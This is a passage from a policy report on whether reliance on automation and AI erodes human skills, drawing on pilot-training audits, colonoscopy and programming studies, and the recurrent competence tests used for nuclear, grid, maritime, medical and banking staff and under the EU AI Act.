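The FAA only partly accepted the auditors' first recommendation. It offered to describe a monitoring pilot's duties but disagreed with "the development of metrics as the basis for training". The auditors replied that airlines needed measurable tasks. The FAA had some reason for caution, because pilots may concentrate on whatever an examiner can measure, and attention is hard to measure. But without some measure, neither an airline nor the FAA can tell whether training has improved pilots' attention.

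The FAA accepted the second recommendation and said that the 2013 rule already met it by adding hand-flown exercises. The auditors objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew these exercises would be enough. This was a fair criticism of the rule as a safeguard against fading skill, because the FAA had chosen the exercises to prevent stalls and upsets. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA, 2016) welcomed the audit for affirming the importance of training, which nobody in the exchange disputed. The disagreement was over whether the FAA should measure the results of that training.

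Both recommendations were "open and unresolved" when the inspector general published the audit in January 2016, and the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General does not state in its public summary how it eventually closed them. Congress took up the same points that July. The U.S. Congress, in the *FAA Extension, Safety, and Security Act of 2016*, gave the FAA 180 days to do four things:

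- develop a process for verifying that airlines train pilots to monitor automation and to control the flight path without it;
- develop metrics or measurable tasks for evaluating how well pilots monitor;
- give inspectors guidance on tracking and assessing pilots' proficiency in manual flight;
- explain to airlines and inspectors how to comply with the 2013 rule.

The second item required the FAA to produce the kind of measure it had just resisted. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, leaders of a House of Representatives committee asked the inspector general to examine how the FAA had carried out these instructions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S. Lawmakers Want Evaluation of Foreign Pilot Training* (2019).

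The inspector general's answer, *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (2022), dealt mainly with training abroad and left how the FAA sets training requirements for US airlines to a future audit. But it found that the FAA did not require airlines to have a policy on managing automation, although the agency had told the auditors that it did. Of 29 national aviation authorities that answered a survey, 22 said they required one.

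The auditors, from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), recommended that the FAA write guidance on such policies and then check that airlines' training was consistent with it. The OIG no longer lists that recommendation as open. The FAA's 2022 circular on flightpath management covers the subject, but it is not binding. The FAA has given airlines much fuller guidance since the first audit, but the public record of these audits contains no measurement of whether US pilots now fly better by hand.

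Other countries have not clearly done better. In the survey, 17 of the 29 authorities said they had analysed whether pilots needed more training in manual flying. Only one of the four respondents in the region that includes the United States said it had. The survey did not ask what the analyses found.

### Accidents since the rule took effect

Accident rates seem to be a more convincing test than simulator grades. Loss of control in flight is the largest category of fatal accidents in commercial aviation, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and the new exercises were mainly meant to prevent it. If the training works, these accidents should have become rarer since March 2019, the deadline for US airlines to comply.

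There have been too few US accidents to tell whether the rule works. The FAA based its estimate of the rule's benefits on 11 accidents in 22 years, or one every two years. At that rate, about four would have occurred between March 2019 and December 2026 if the rule had done nothing, and about two if it had halved the risk. But assuming that accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, there would be two or fewer about a quarter of the time even if the rule did nothing, compared with about 70 percent of the time if it halved the risk. A low count would therefore be only weak evidence that the rule works. It would take about 40 years to detect a halving of the risk reliably.

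Any fall in accidents since the training rule could have other causes. The 2010 law that led to the rule also required first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate. Airlines have since developed systems for identifying risks in their own operations, aircraft and warning systems have improved, and the pandemic disrupted flying soon after the rule's compliance date.

Counting accidents worldwide would give larger numbers, but it would mix different causes and different rules. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, two days before the US deadline, killing 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAX 8s with a new automatic system that pilots reportedly did not know about at the time of the first crash. The system activated repeatedly on the Lion Air flight, and the crew could not recover. Including these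 two accidents would make the years before the deadline look much worse, and the years after it better by comparison, for reasons that have little to do with American simulator training.

Countries are also hard to compare because few have no requirement. In *FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft*, 26 of the 29 authorities said they required airlines to train pilots in at least one hand-flown scenario. Some requirements do differ. For example, US airlines must train pilots in full-stall recovery, but only 2 of 11 authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic required it. But the accidents that might show the effect of one exercise are even rarer than those that all the required training is meant to prevent.

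Even a clear improvement in the accident record might not reflect better hand flying. The Flight Safety Foundation also reports that in most fatal loss-of-control accidents between 2001 and 2010, the crew had lost awareness of what the aircraft was doing. Better handling can help a pilot recover once he notices the problem, but it doesn't ensure that he will notice. The accident record is therefore a poor basis for judging whether the rule preserves manual skill.

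Simulator grades could show a change much sooner than accident records, because they cover every pilot and don't depend on crashes. Airlines with an Advanced Qualification Program could grade the same hand-flown tasks at First Look every year to see whether pilots arrived for training with better manual skills as the required exercises became routine. They would also need to record whether the flight director and autothrottle were on, since Gillen's results suggest that pilots who appear competent with them can fall below the standard without them.

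## Does working with AI weaken skills, and can a test show it?

Most of the pilot studies graded people once, after years of flying with automation. Medicine can offer better evidence, because some clinics recorded how much their doctors found before AI arrived. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

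### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Nobody can tell from a single patient whether the doctor missed something, so the rate means little until it covers many patients.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected polyps on the screen. It switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies in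 the three months before and after AI arrived. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after it arrived, while doctors got used to the system.

The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before they began using AI and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to show whether the doctors had begun to miss more dangerous growths.

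Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covers 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with and without AI. Doctors may have hurried if they were busier, but they also had less screening to do, so their total workload may not have risen much. Data on how long they spent inspecting each bowel would help to settle this, but the researchers had none.

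The patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the second were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex made almost no difference. However, the researchers did not know why 37 percent of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for that. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a commentary by a Stanford gastroenterologist, argued that differences between the patients probably still affected the comparison. Chance may also have contributed. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, and unusually high rates over three months are often followed by more ordinary ones.

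In an analysis of 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Yet when the Polish doctors used AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before it was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the AI helped them as much as it had helped doctors in the trials, something else was lowering detection even when they used it. That could have been a decline in their skill or a change in the patients.

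Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The doctors still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They point to an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. If attention was the problem, a quota of unaided cases might not solve it, since these doctors already did nearly half their colonoscopies unaided.

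Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the finding more favourably in a letter with the same title as the study. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other things, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. They called this skill reallocation and considered it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that rigorous trials should come next.

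### Later studies of colonoscopy

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. This measure is easier to record than the adenoma detection rate because it needs no laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

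| Endoscopists | Before AI | While using AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, their rate was still higher than at the start, but almost all of that increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which pushed up the group's overall rate. The group had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

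The experienced doctors' rate barely changed in Norway. The results are statistically compatible with a fall of up to 24 percent in their odds of finding a polyp. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by an estimated 31 percent. A drop that large therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. The AI had never raised the experienced doctors' rate, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

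Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm to the Norwegians' skills may have worn off. That would reassure a hospital that planned to give up its AI permanently, but less so one whose system fails overnight, because a poor first week might not show up in an average over several months.

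A Japanese study makes the timing explanation less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) describes a centre that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors kept working both with and without it, as the Polish doctors did. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them done without AI, unaided detection did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates. However, three years of ordinary experience could have masked a small loss of skill, and all the data came from one centre. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the results reassuring but also noted that the research team included developers of the AI.

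The Japanese results started an argument over whether the adenoma detection rate is the right test. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East suggested that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The researchers answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for the AI to have made much difference. They thought unmeasured differences between patients were a more likely cause. Either way, the detection rate counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large one, so a doctor could keep a good rate while missing more of the growths that matter most.

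In one small study, AI seems to have helped people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than those who had trained conventionally. Six doctors took part, too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent.

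*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The Norwegian and Japanese studies did not find the same effect, so skill loss among experienced endoscopists is best treated as a plausible but unconfirmed risk.

### Programmers learning a new tool

There is stronger evidence that people who do a new task with AI may never learn to do it themselves. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The researchers randomly gave half of them a chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks with Trio and then took a quiz on it without AI.

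According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the research, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group averaged 67 percent. The gap was large for such a short session, at about three-quarters of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more. The AI group did not finish significantly faster.

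More than half of the participants had at least seven years' experience, so the risk of not learning isn't limited to beginners. They took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show how long the gap would last, or whether people who needed Trio for their jobs would soon catch up. The assistant also ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when using AI agents, because users don't have to think through a series of questions.

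Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
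| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Participants chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. The groups were also small, so the scores are only weak evidence that people can learn while using AI.

Students show a similar pattern. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. Two days later, 65 percent of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 45 percent of those with AI. One student without AI could remember nothing, compared with 12 with AI. Recalling a line doesn't show that a student can write a program, but the students without AI also did better on the retention quiz as a whole. They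 had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may explain some of their advantage.

In office work, AI may leave people's own ability unchanged. Shen and Tamkin describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI helped people write better performance reviews and welcome emails, but the improvement did not carry over when they later worked alone.

Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports a more worrying result from randomised trials in which 1,222 people did tasks including mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their performance while they had it, but they then did significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers. Giving up early would be a serious weakness in someone who had to take over from a failed system, even if they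 still had the necessary knowledge.

### Accepting a wrong answer

People can also follow bad advice on a problem they could have solved alone. The clearest way to detect this is to ask for their answer before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, did this with a group that included students. In the study, correct AI feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

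These figures also show why people defer to the AI. If the effects stayed the same however often the AI was wrong, it would have to be wrong in about 74 percent of cases before it made the participants less accurate overall. For a student, the figure would be about 58 percent. Following good advice is usually sensible, and a hospital that trained its staff to distrust every suggestion could do more harm than good. The danger is greatest when a system that used to be reliable gets worse without anyone noticing.

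Doctors may recognise what an image shows and still follow the AI's advice about what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast images while an AI gave misleading risk estimates. The trainees assigned each image a standard category for how suspicious it looked, and separately recommended what should happen to the patient. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed their recommendation to follow the AI. They had read these images correctly, so practice at reading images would not have corrected the mistake.

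Early-career staff seem to be most at risk. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, a study of how AI assistance can lead to diagnostic errors, concluded that young pathologists were the most vulnerable. All of this evidence comes from tests and simulations, in which no patient depended on the answer. In real work, people may check the AI more carefully, or they may check it less carefully because they have less time.

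### Which effects a recurrent test would catch

Losing a skill, never acquiring it and deferring to a wrong answer would produce different results in a test.

| Effect | Result with the AI off | Result when the AI is wrong | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | Worse than the person's earlier results | The person may no longer recognise the error | A recurrent test without AI, followed by practice |
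| Never acquiring a skill | Poor from the start | The person cannot recognise the error | A training rule, with a test before the person works with AI |
| Deferring to a wrong answer | As good as before | The person accepts the error despite being able to do better | A test that includes errors in the AI's advice |

A recurrent test without AI is best at detecting lost skill, but only if there is an earlier result to compare it with. An organisation that starts testing years after it adopts AI may find that its staff perform poorly but be unable to tell how far their skills have fallen, as Gillen was with the pilots. Hospitals could therefore measure unaided performance before they introduce an AI system.

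Even with a baseline, a formal test could miss a problem of attention. If the Polish doctors were less careful on ordinary days without AI, they might still concentrate fully in front of an examiner. Comparing results from routine work, as Budzyń and colleagues did, avoids this. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, which could reveal a decline across a department. Judging one endoscopist this way would be harder, because each performs too few colonoscopies in a few months to give a reliable rate.

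Someone who never learned a skill might get the same low score every year. A test that looks only for decline would miss this, while a fixed pass mark would catch it, though possibly after the person had spent years in the job and had to be taught the work from the beginning. That is the reason for a rule that people learn the basics before they rely on AI. Ophthalmology Times' *Using medical AI as 'autopilot' risks deskilling of clinicians* (2026), a report on the proposals by Ong and colleagues, uses the term "never skilling" for the risk that people never learn the skill.

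Employers may not notice the problem without such a rule. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use at work mostly show how people apply skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure whether people are learning, but not across a whole workforce. The paper claims that current measures could fail to detect AI eroding learning on a large scale, but not that this is already happening.

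People who defer to AI could pass every test they take without it, because their own skill is intact. Finding them requires a test in which the AI is running and gives some wrong answers, such as the reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose. An authority that required only tests without AI would therefore miss the deference that lets a faulty system's errors through during routine work.

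Any test without AI also needs supervision. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25 percent still did. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules. An examiner watches an airline pilot's proficiency check, and an online test for office workers would need some equivalent.

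### How the evidence compares with that for pilots

AI research offers better evidence than the pilot research described earlier on whether people learn less when a machine does the work. Shen and Tamkin assigned people to their two groups at random, so differences in background are unlikely to explain the gap between them. The main comparisons of pilots' hand flying did not use random assignment. However, the AI trials lasted only about an hour, while the pilots had used automation for years.

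The evidence that experienced people lose skills is somewhat firmer for pilots than for endoscopists. *Flying the Needles* found a loss in a random sample of pilots, and Budzyń and colleagues cite that result in their reply as a sign that the effect they observed also occurs elsewhere. In colonoscopy, the main evidence of loss comes from 19 doctors over a few months, and two later studies did not find it. Pilots are also easier to test because they can all face the same failure in a simulator, whereas endoscopists see different patients and nobody knows how many adenomas they missed.

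In the 2018 simulator experiment, researchers also tested unpredictable training as a remedy for pilots. None of these AI studies tested whether regular practice without AI keeps experienced staff competent, which a practice requirement would assume.

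## Which authorities outside aviation already test people's ability to take over?

Some authorities outside aviation already make people prove that they can run a system when its automatic controls fail. American nuclear plant operators take a yearly test that resembles a pilot's proficiency check. Hospitals and banks mostly have to test their plans and computers, while laws on AI call for competent people but don't require anyone to test them. Lawmakers wrote most of the older rules for ordinary automation, so an authority that wanted to cover AI tools might be able to extend its rules or might need new powers.

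### Nuclear reactor operators

In the United States, the eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* requires anyone who works the controls of a nuclear reactor, or directs that work, to hold a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, a licence lasts six years and is valid only for a particular plant. To keep it, operators must pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years.

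A nuclear plant's owner normally tests its operators under a programme that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved. The NRC can ask for copies of the tests, or examine operators itself instead of relying on the owner's report that they passed. If an operator fails, the NRC may require more training, and proof of it, before the operator returns to duty.

The standard training programme contains 27 tasks, though plants leave out any that don't apply to their design. Operators practise 12 of them every year and the other 15 every two years, either in the plant or on a simulator. In some tasks, operators do by hand what automation could do, such as controlling the water supply to the steam generators during startup and shutdown, and changing the reactor's power by at least 10 percent. Others are emergencies, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. The task most like an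 AI-off drill, which operators practise every two years, is dealing with a fault in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction.

Senior operators get credit for a listed task if they direct it while someone else performs it. The NRC may also let a plant replace the list with a training programme that the plant bases on its own analysis of the job and revises according to how staff perform at work. Airlines have a similar choice between the standard rules and an Advanced Qualification Program. Plant operators must take the yearly operating test either way.

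Operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming their duties. The requirement keeps them familiar with the plant, but an operator could meet it by watching a reactor run steadily for weeks. Meeting it therefore doesn't prove manual skill, and the same is true of the pilots' rule on recent take-offs and landings.

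Plant owners have to keep their simulators accurate. According to the NRC, they must test a simulator's performance throughout its life, keep each set of results for four years and correct any discrepancies. Under a related rule in the eCFR, simulators for plants licensed under Part 53, a newer set of regulations, must model the reactor's most recent load of fuel. An AI tool would be harder to simulate accurately if its supplier updated it every few weeks.

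Part 55 already allows the NRC to impose further requirements on licensed operators "by rule, regulation, or order" to protect health and limit danger. If plants began using AI to advise their operators, the NRC could require those operators to show that they can manage without it, and Congress would not have to pass a new law.

These requirements were in force in August 2026, but they may change. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise all its regulations and issue final rules by November 2026.

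### Electricity grid operators

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that alarm software at an Ohio utility had stopped working more than an hour before the failure spread across the region. The control-room staff did not realise this and took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

Congress responded by making reliability standards for the power grid compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. People who run the high-voltage grid in real time must hold a NERC certificate. They pass an exam once and can then renew the certificate every three years by completing approved training, some of it in simulations. Their employer must also check that they can perform its critical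 tasks, but only once unless those tasks change.

The standards are stricter about restarting the grid after a blackout. Operators train for this every year. Regional coordinators run two restoration drills a year. They must ask each transmission operator (a company that runs part of the network) named in their plans to join at least one drill every two years, and the company must take part when asked. The drills test how well teams work together in an emergency, but participants don't individually pass or fail.

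Control centres must also test their backup arrangements every year and run on them for at least two hours. The backup may well have the same kind of software as the main centre, so staff could pass without showing that they can manage the grid with less help from computers.

Another standard requires transmission operators to assess the condition of their network at least every 30 minutes, even when their analysis software has failed. They could then rely on a person, a second program or a neighbouring company. A regulator could write a similar rule for AI that sets the required result and lets each organisation choose its fallback.

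FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, so it could use its existing powers to start the process of requiring a drill without AI, though NERC would draft the details.

### Ships' officers

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose, and the navigation system had started estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The officers did not notice for about 34 hours, by which time the ship was some 17 miles off course. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automated navigation and inadequate training among the causes.

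The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, sets training standards for ships' officers in a convention known as STCW. Before national authorities certify officers to take charge of a navigational watch on ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, the officers must show that they can find the ship's position without satellites. They learn to do so from landmarks, the ship's speed and heading, and the sun and stars.

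Officers don't have to show again that they can navigate by the stars to stay qualified. They must renew their certificates every five years, but 12 months of service at sea in that period is normally enough evidence of competence, and passing a test is only one of the alternatives. An officer who has relied on a satellite display for 20 years can therefore keep the certificate without having used the stars since training.

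The main treaty on safety at sea, SOLAS, has a better model for an AI-off drill. At least once every three months, crews must practise emergency steering on their own ship, with the equipment they would use in an emergency. This includes controlling the rudder directly from the steering machinery compartment. Officers must also test the manual steering after using the autopilot for a long time, and before entering waters that require special caution. The drills give crews regular practice at taking over, but nobody has to grade each person.

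The IMO could amend the STCW rules to add a recurrent test of navigation without satellites or AI. Such amendments normally take effect unless enough countries object, so each government would not have to ratify the change. A country could also set a stricter rule for the officers it certifies.

### Air traffic controllers and the FAA's AI tool

Controllers can keep aircraft apart without radar by using pilots' position reports and leaving much larger gaps. The FAA's manual for controllers still contains procedures for this. Fewer flights can operate safely this way, so the fallback depends on reducing traffic as well as on controllers' skill.

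FAA controllers qualify for each working position at their own facility and then take recurrent training. European Union rules are more explicit about reassessment. A controller's authorisation to work at a particular unit lasts no more than three years. To renew it, the controller must take refresher training, which covers abnormal and emergency situations, and pass a competence assessment.

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI tool to plan traffic around Washington, D.C. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* that the tool, Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing. It predicts congestion hours or days ahead and recommends changes to schedules and routes. SMART does not control aircraft, and FAA staff must review its recommendations. Klawans (2026)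 reported in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* that officials at a command centre in Virginia pass the recommendations to controllers, who can ignore them.

Twenty-five Democratic lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART in a letter dated 9 October (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They had seen no safety evaluation and knew of no effort to train staff to use the tool. Several sources had told them that frontline workers heard about it only days before it started, or not at all. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Must Pause Use of AI-Based SMART ATC System, Lawmakers Say*, reported their complaint that the controllers' union had no part in the tool's design, testing or training.

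In November, BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026) reported that the FAA was nevertheless extending SMART to every US centre that handles aircraft between airports. In the Washington trial, the FAA had rerouted 180 flights, saving about 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. Later that month, House Democrats asked for details of safety testing, staff training and oversight, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026).

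The FAA does not appear to have published a standard for what staff must be able to do without SMART. Controllers can ignore SMART's recommendations, but having that option does not give them practice at working without it. They do not need SMART to keep aircraft apart, so losing it should cause delays before danger. The staff who plan traffic flows are more likely to lose a skill, because SMART does part of their job. The FAA could test them by having them plan for a stormy day using only weather reports, airline schedules and their ordinary tools. It employs these staff, so it could introduce the test through internal orders.

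### Hospitals and medical laboratories

US hospitals have to prepare for computer failures, but the rules mostly concern their plans. Federal rules on health data security require a hospital to have an "emergency mode operation plan" that lets it continue critical processes while protecting patients' electronic records. Testing the plan is "addressable", meaning that a hospital can use an alternative if it documents why testing would not be reasonable and appropriate. A hospital could therefore comply without showing that its doctors can work safely when computers are down.

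Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, must also hold two emergency exercises a year. They plan for a range of hazards and can largely choose the scenario, so one hospital might practise for the loss of its AI tools and another for a flood. In some years, one of the exercises can be a discussion around a table, in which nobody treats even a simulated patient.

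Hospital staff need practice working without their computer systems. In May 2024 a ransomware attack disabled electronic records at Ascension, a large US hospital group, and staff spent weeks using paper. An AI failure might leave the records available but disable the tool that sorts urgent scans, so a useful drill would have to specify which system was unavailable.

US medical laboratories have a much stricter rule for one task, examining Pap smears, the slides used to look for signs of cervical cancer. Everyone who does this work must take a test every year. They normally have two hours to examine ten slides and must score at least 90 percent. Those who fail take another test, and those who fail again must complete extra training and take a longer test. Until they pass the longer test, the laboratory must have someone re-examine their slides. After a third failure, they must stop this work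 until they complete at least 35 hours of further education and pass another test.

Congress called for the testing in 1988, after newspapers reported that laboratories had missed cancers, but nationwide testing did not start until 2005. An authority can therefore regularly test individual medical workers, with real consequences for failure, but the details can take years to settle, even for a task with known answers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare and enforces these laboratory rules, could require candidates to take the test without AI. Ten slides a year measure skill only roughly, however, because one serious mistake can decide the result.

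The United States requires doctors who interpret mammograms to keep in practice, but it does not require recurrent tests of each doctor's skill. Under a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation, they must have read at least 960 mammograms in the previous two years. None of those readings has to be done without AI, so a doctor could meet the quota while always seeing an AI's marks on the image. The FDA could amend the regulation to require a minimum number of unaided readings.

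The UK's breast screening programme already tests its readers through a scheme called PERFORMS, in which they regularly interpret sets of difficult mammograms whose correct results are known. The scheme mainly helps readers to assess themselves and improve. If a hospital kept AI out of these exercises, it could compare each reader's results over time and detect a decline in their unaided skill. To keep readers' trust, it might have to use the results to support them rather than punish them.

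### Banks

Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, banks must test the computer systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. They must also test their continuity and recovery plans yearly, including the switch from main systems to backups. Institutions that supervisors select must also undergo a more demanding exercise at least every three years, in which security experts attack their live systems as criminals might.

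AI tools that support a critical function fall within these rules because they are computer systems. But a bank can pass a test by switching to another system, such as a backup fraud-detection model, without any analyst investigating a payment unaided. DORA also requires staff training, but not a recurrent test of how well each person can work without computers.

UK rules require banks to identify their important services, such as making payments, and set limits on disruption to each, beyond which the harm would be intolerable. Banks then test whether they can stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. Since 31 March 2025, they have had to be able to stay within them. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervise the banks, can examine their assessments and press them to fix weaknesses.

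This approach could work well for AI, because a service limit applies whether the bank falls back on another model or on people. Supervisors could use it as the basis for the one-day payments test without AI described earlier. Testing each analyst would need a separate standard of competence, which neither set of resilience rules contains.

### What the EU AI Act demands

The EU AI Act requires organisations to oversee their AI and help staff understand it, but not to stay able to work without it. The Act could have included such a general duty because it applies across sectors, including some that have no professional licence.

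The EU AI Act's *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, reject its output and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. These features help a person intervene, but they do not provide another way to do the AI's work.

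The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The European Commission's *Article 26* does not define competence or set an examination, a pass mark or a retesting interval. Organisations may decide how to arrange their staff to carry out the oversight measures that the developer has specified.

The competence Article 26 requires is mainly the ability to supervise AI. Someone might need to know the underlying work to supervise well, but the article does not require them to show that they could do that work without the AI. Yet an organisation must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The law can therefore require a hospital to stop using an AI system without requiring proof that the hospital can continue the same service.

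Organisations still have a reason to test their overseers. A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. After a serious failure, test results would help an organisation show that it had chosen competent people. But each organisation can decide what evidence to collect.

Article 4 covers a wider range of AI systems but requires less of staff. It concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the knowledge and skills to use AI in an informed way and understand its possible benefits and harms. A programmer could have excellent AI literacy and still be unable to program without an AI assistant, so even full compliance would not show that staff can do the work without AI.

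The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the two versions. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual.

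Lawmakers said strict obligations would not suit every organisation and were a particular burden on smaller companies. Even the earlier wording of Article 4 did not require employers to measure what staff knew, according to guidance from Spain's AI regulator, AESIA. The change therefore did not abolish a test, but it makes Article 4 a weaker basis for introducing one. The policy group interface found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. It argues that training should reflect a worker's role and tasks, and that its results should be measurable.

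The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but postponed their application. They will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as certain medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, one year later than planned.

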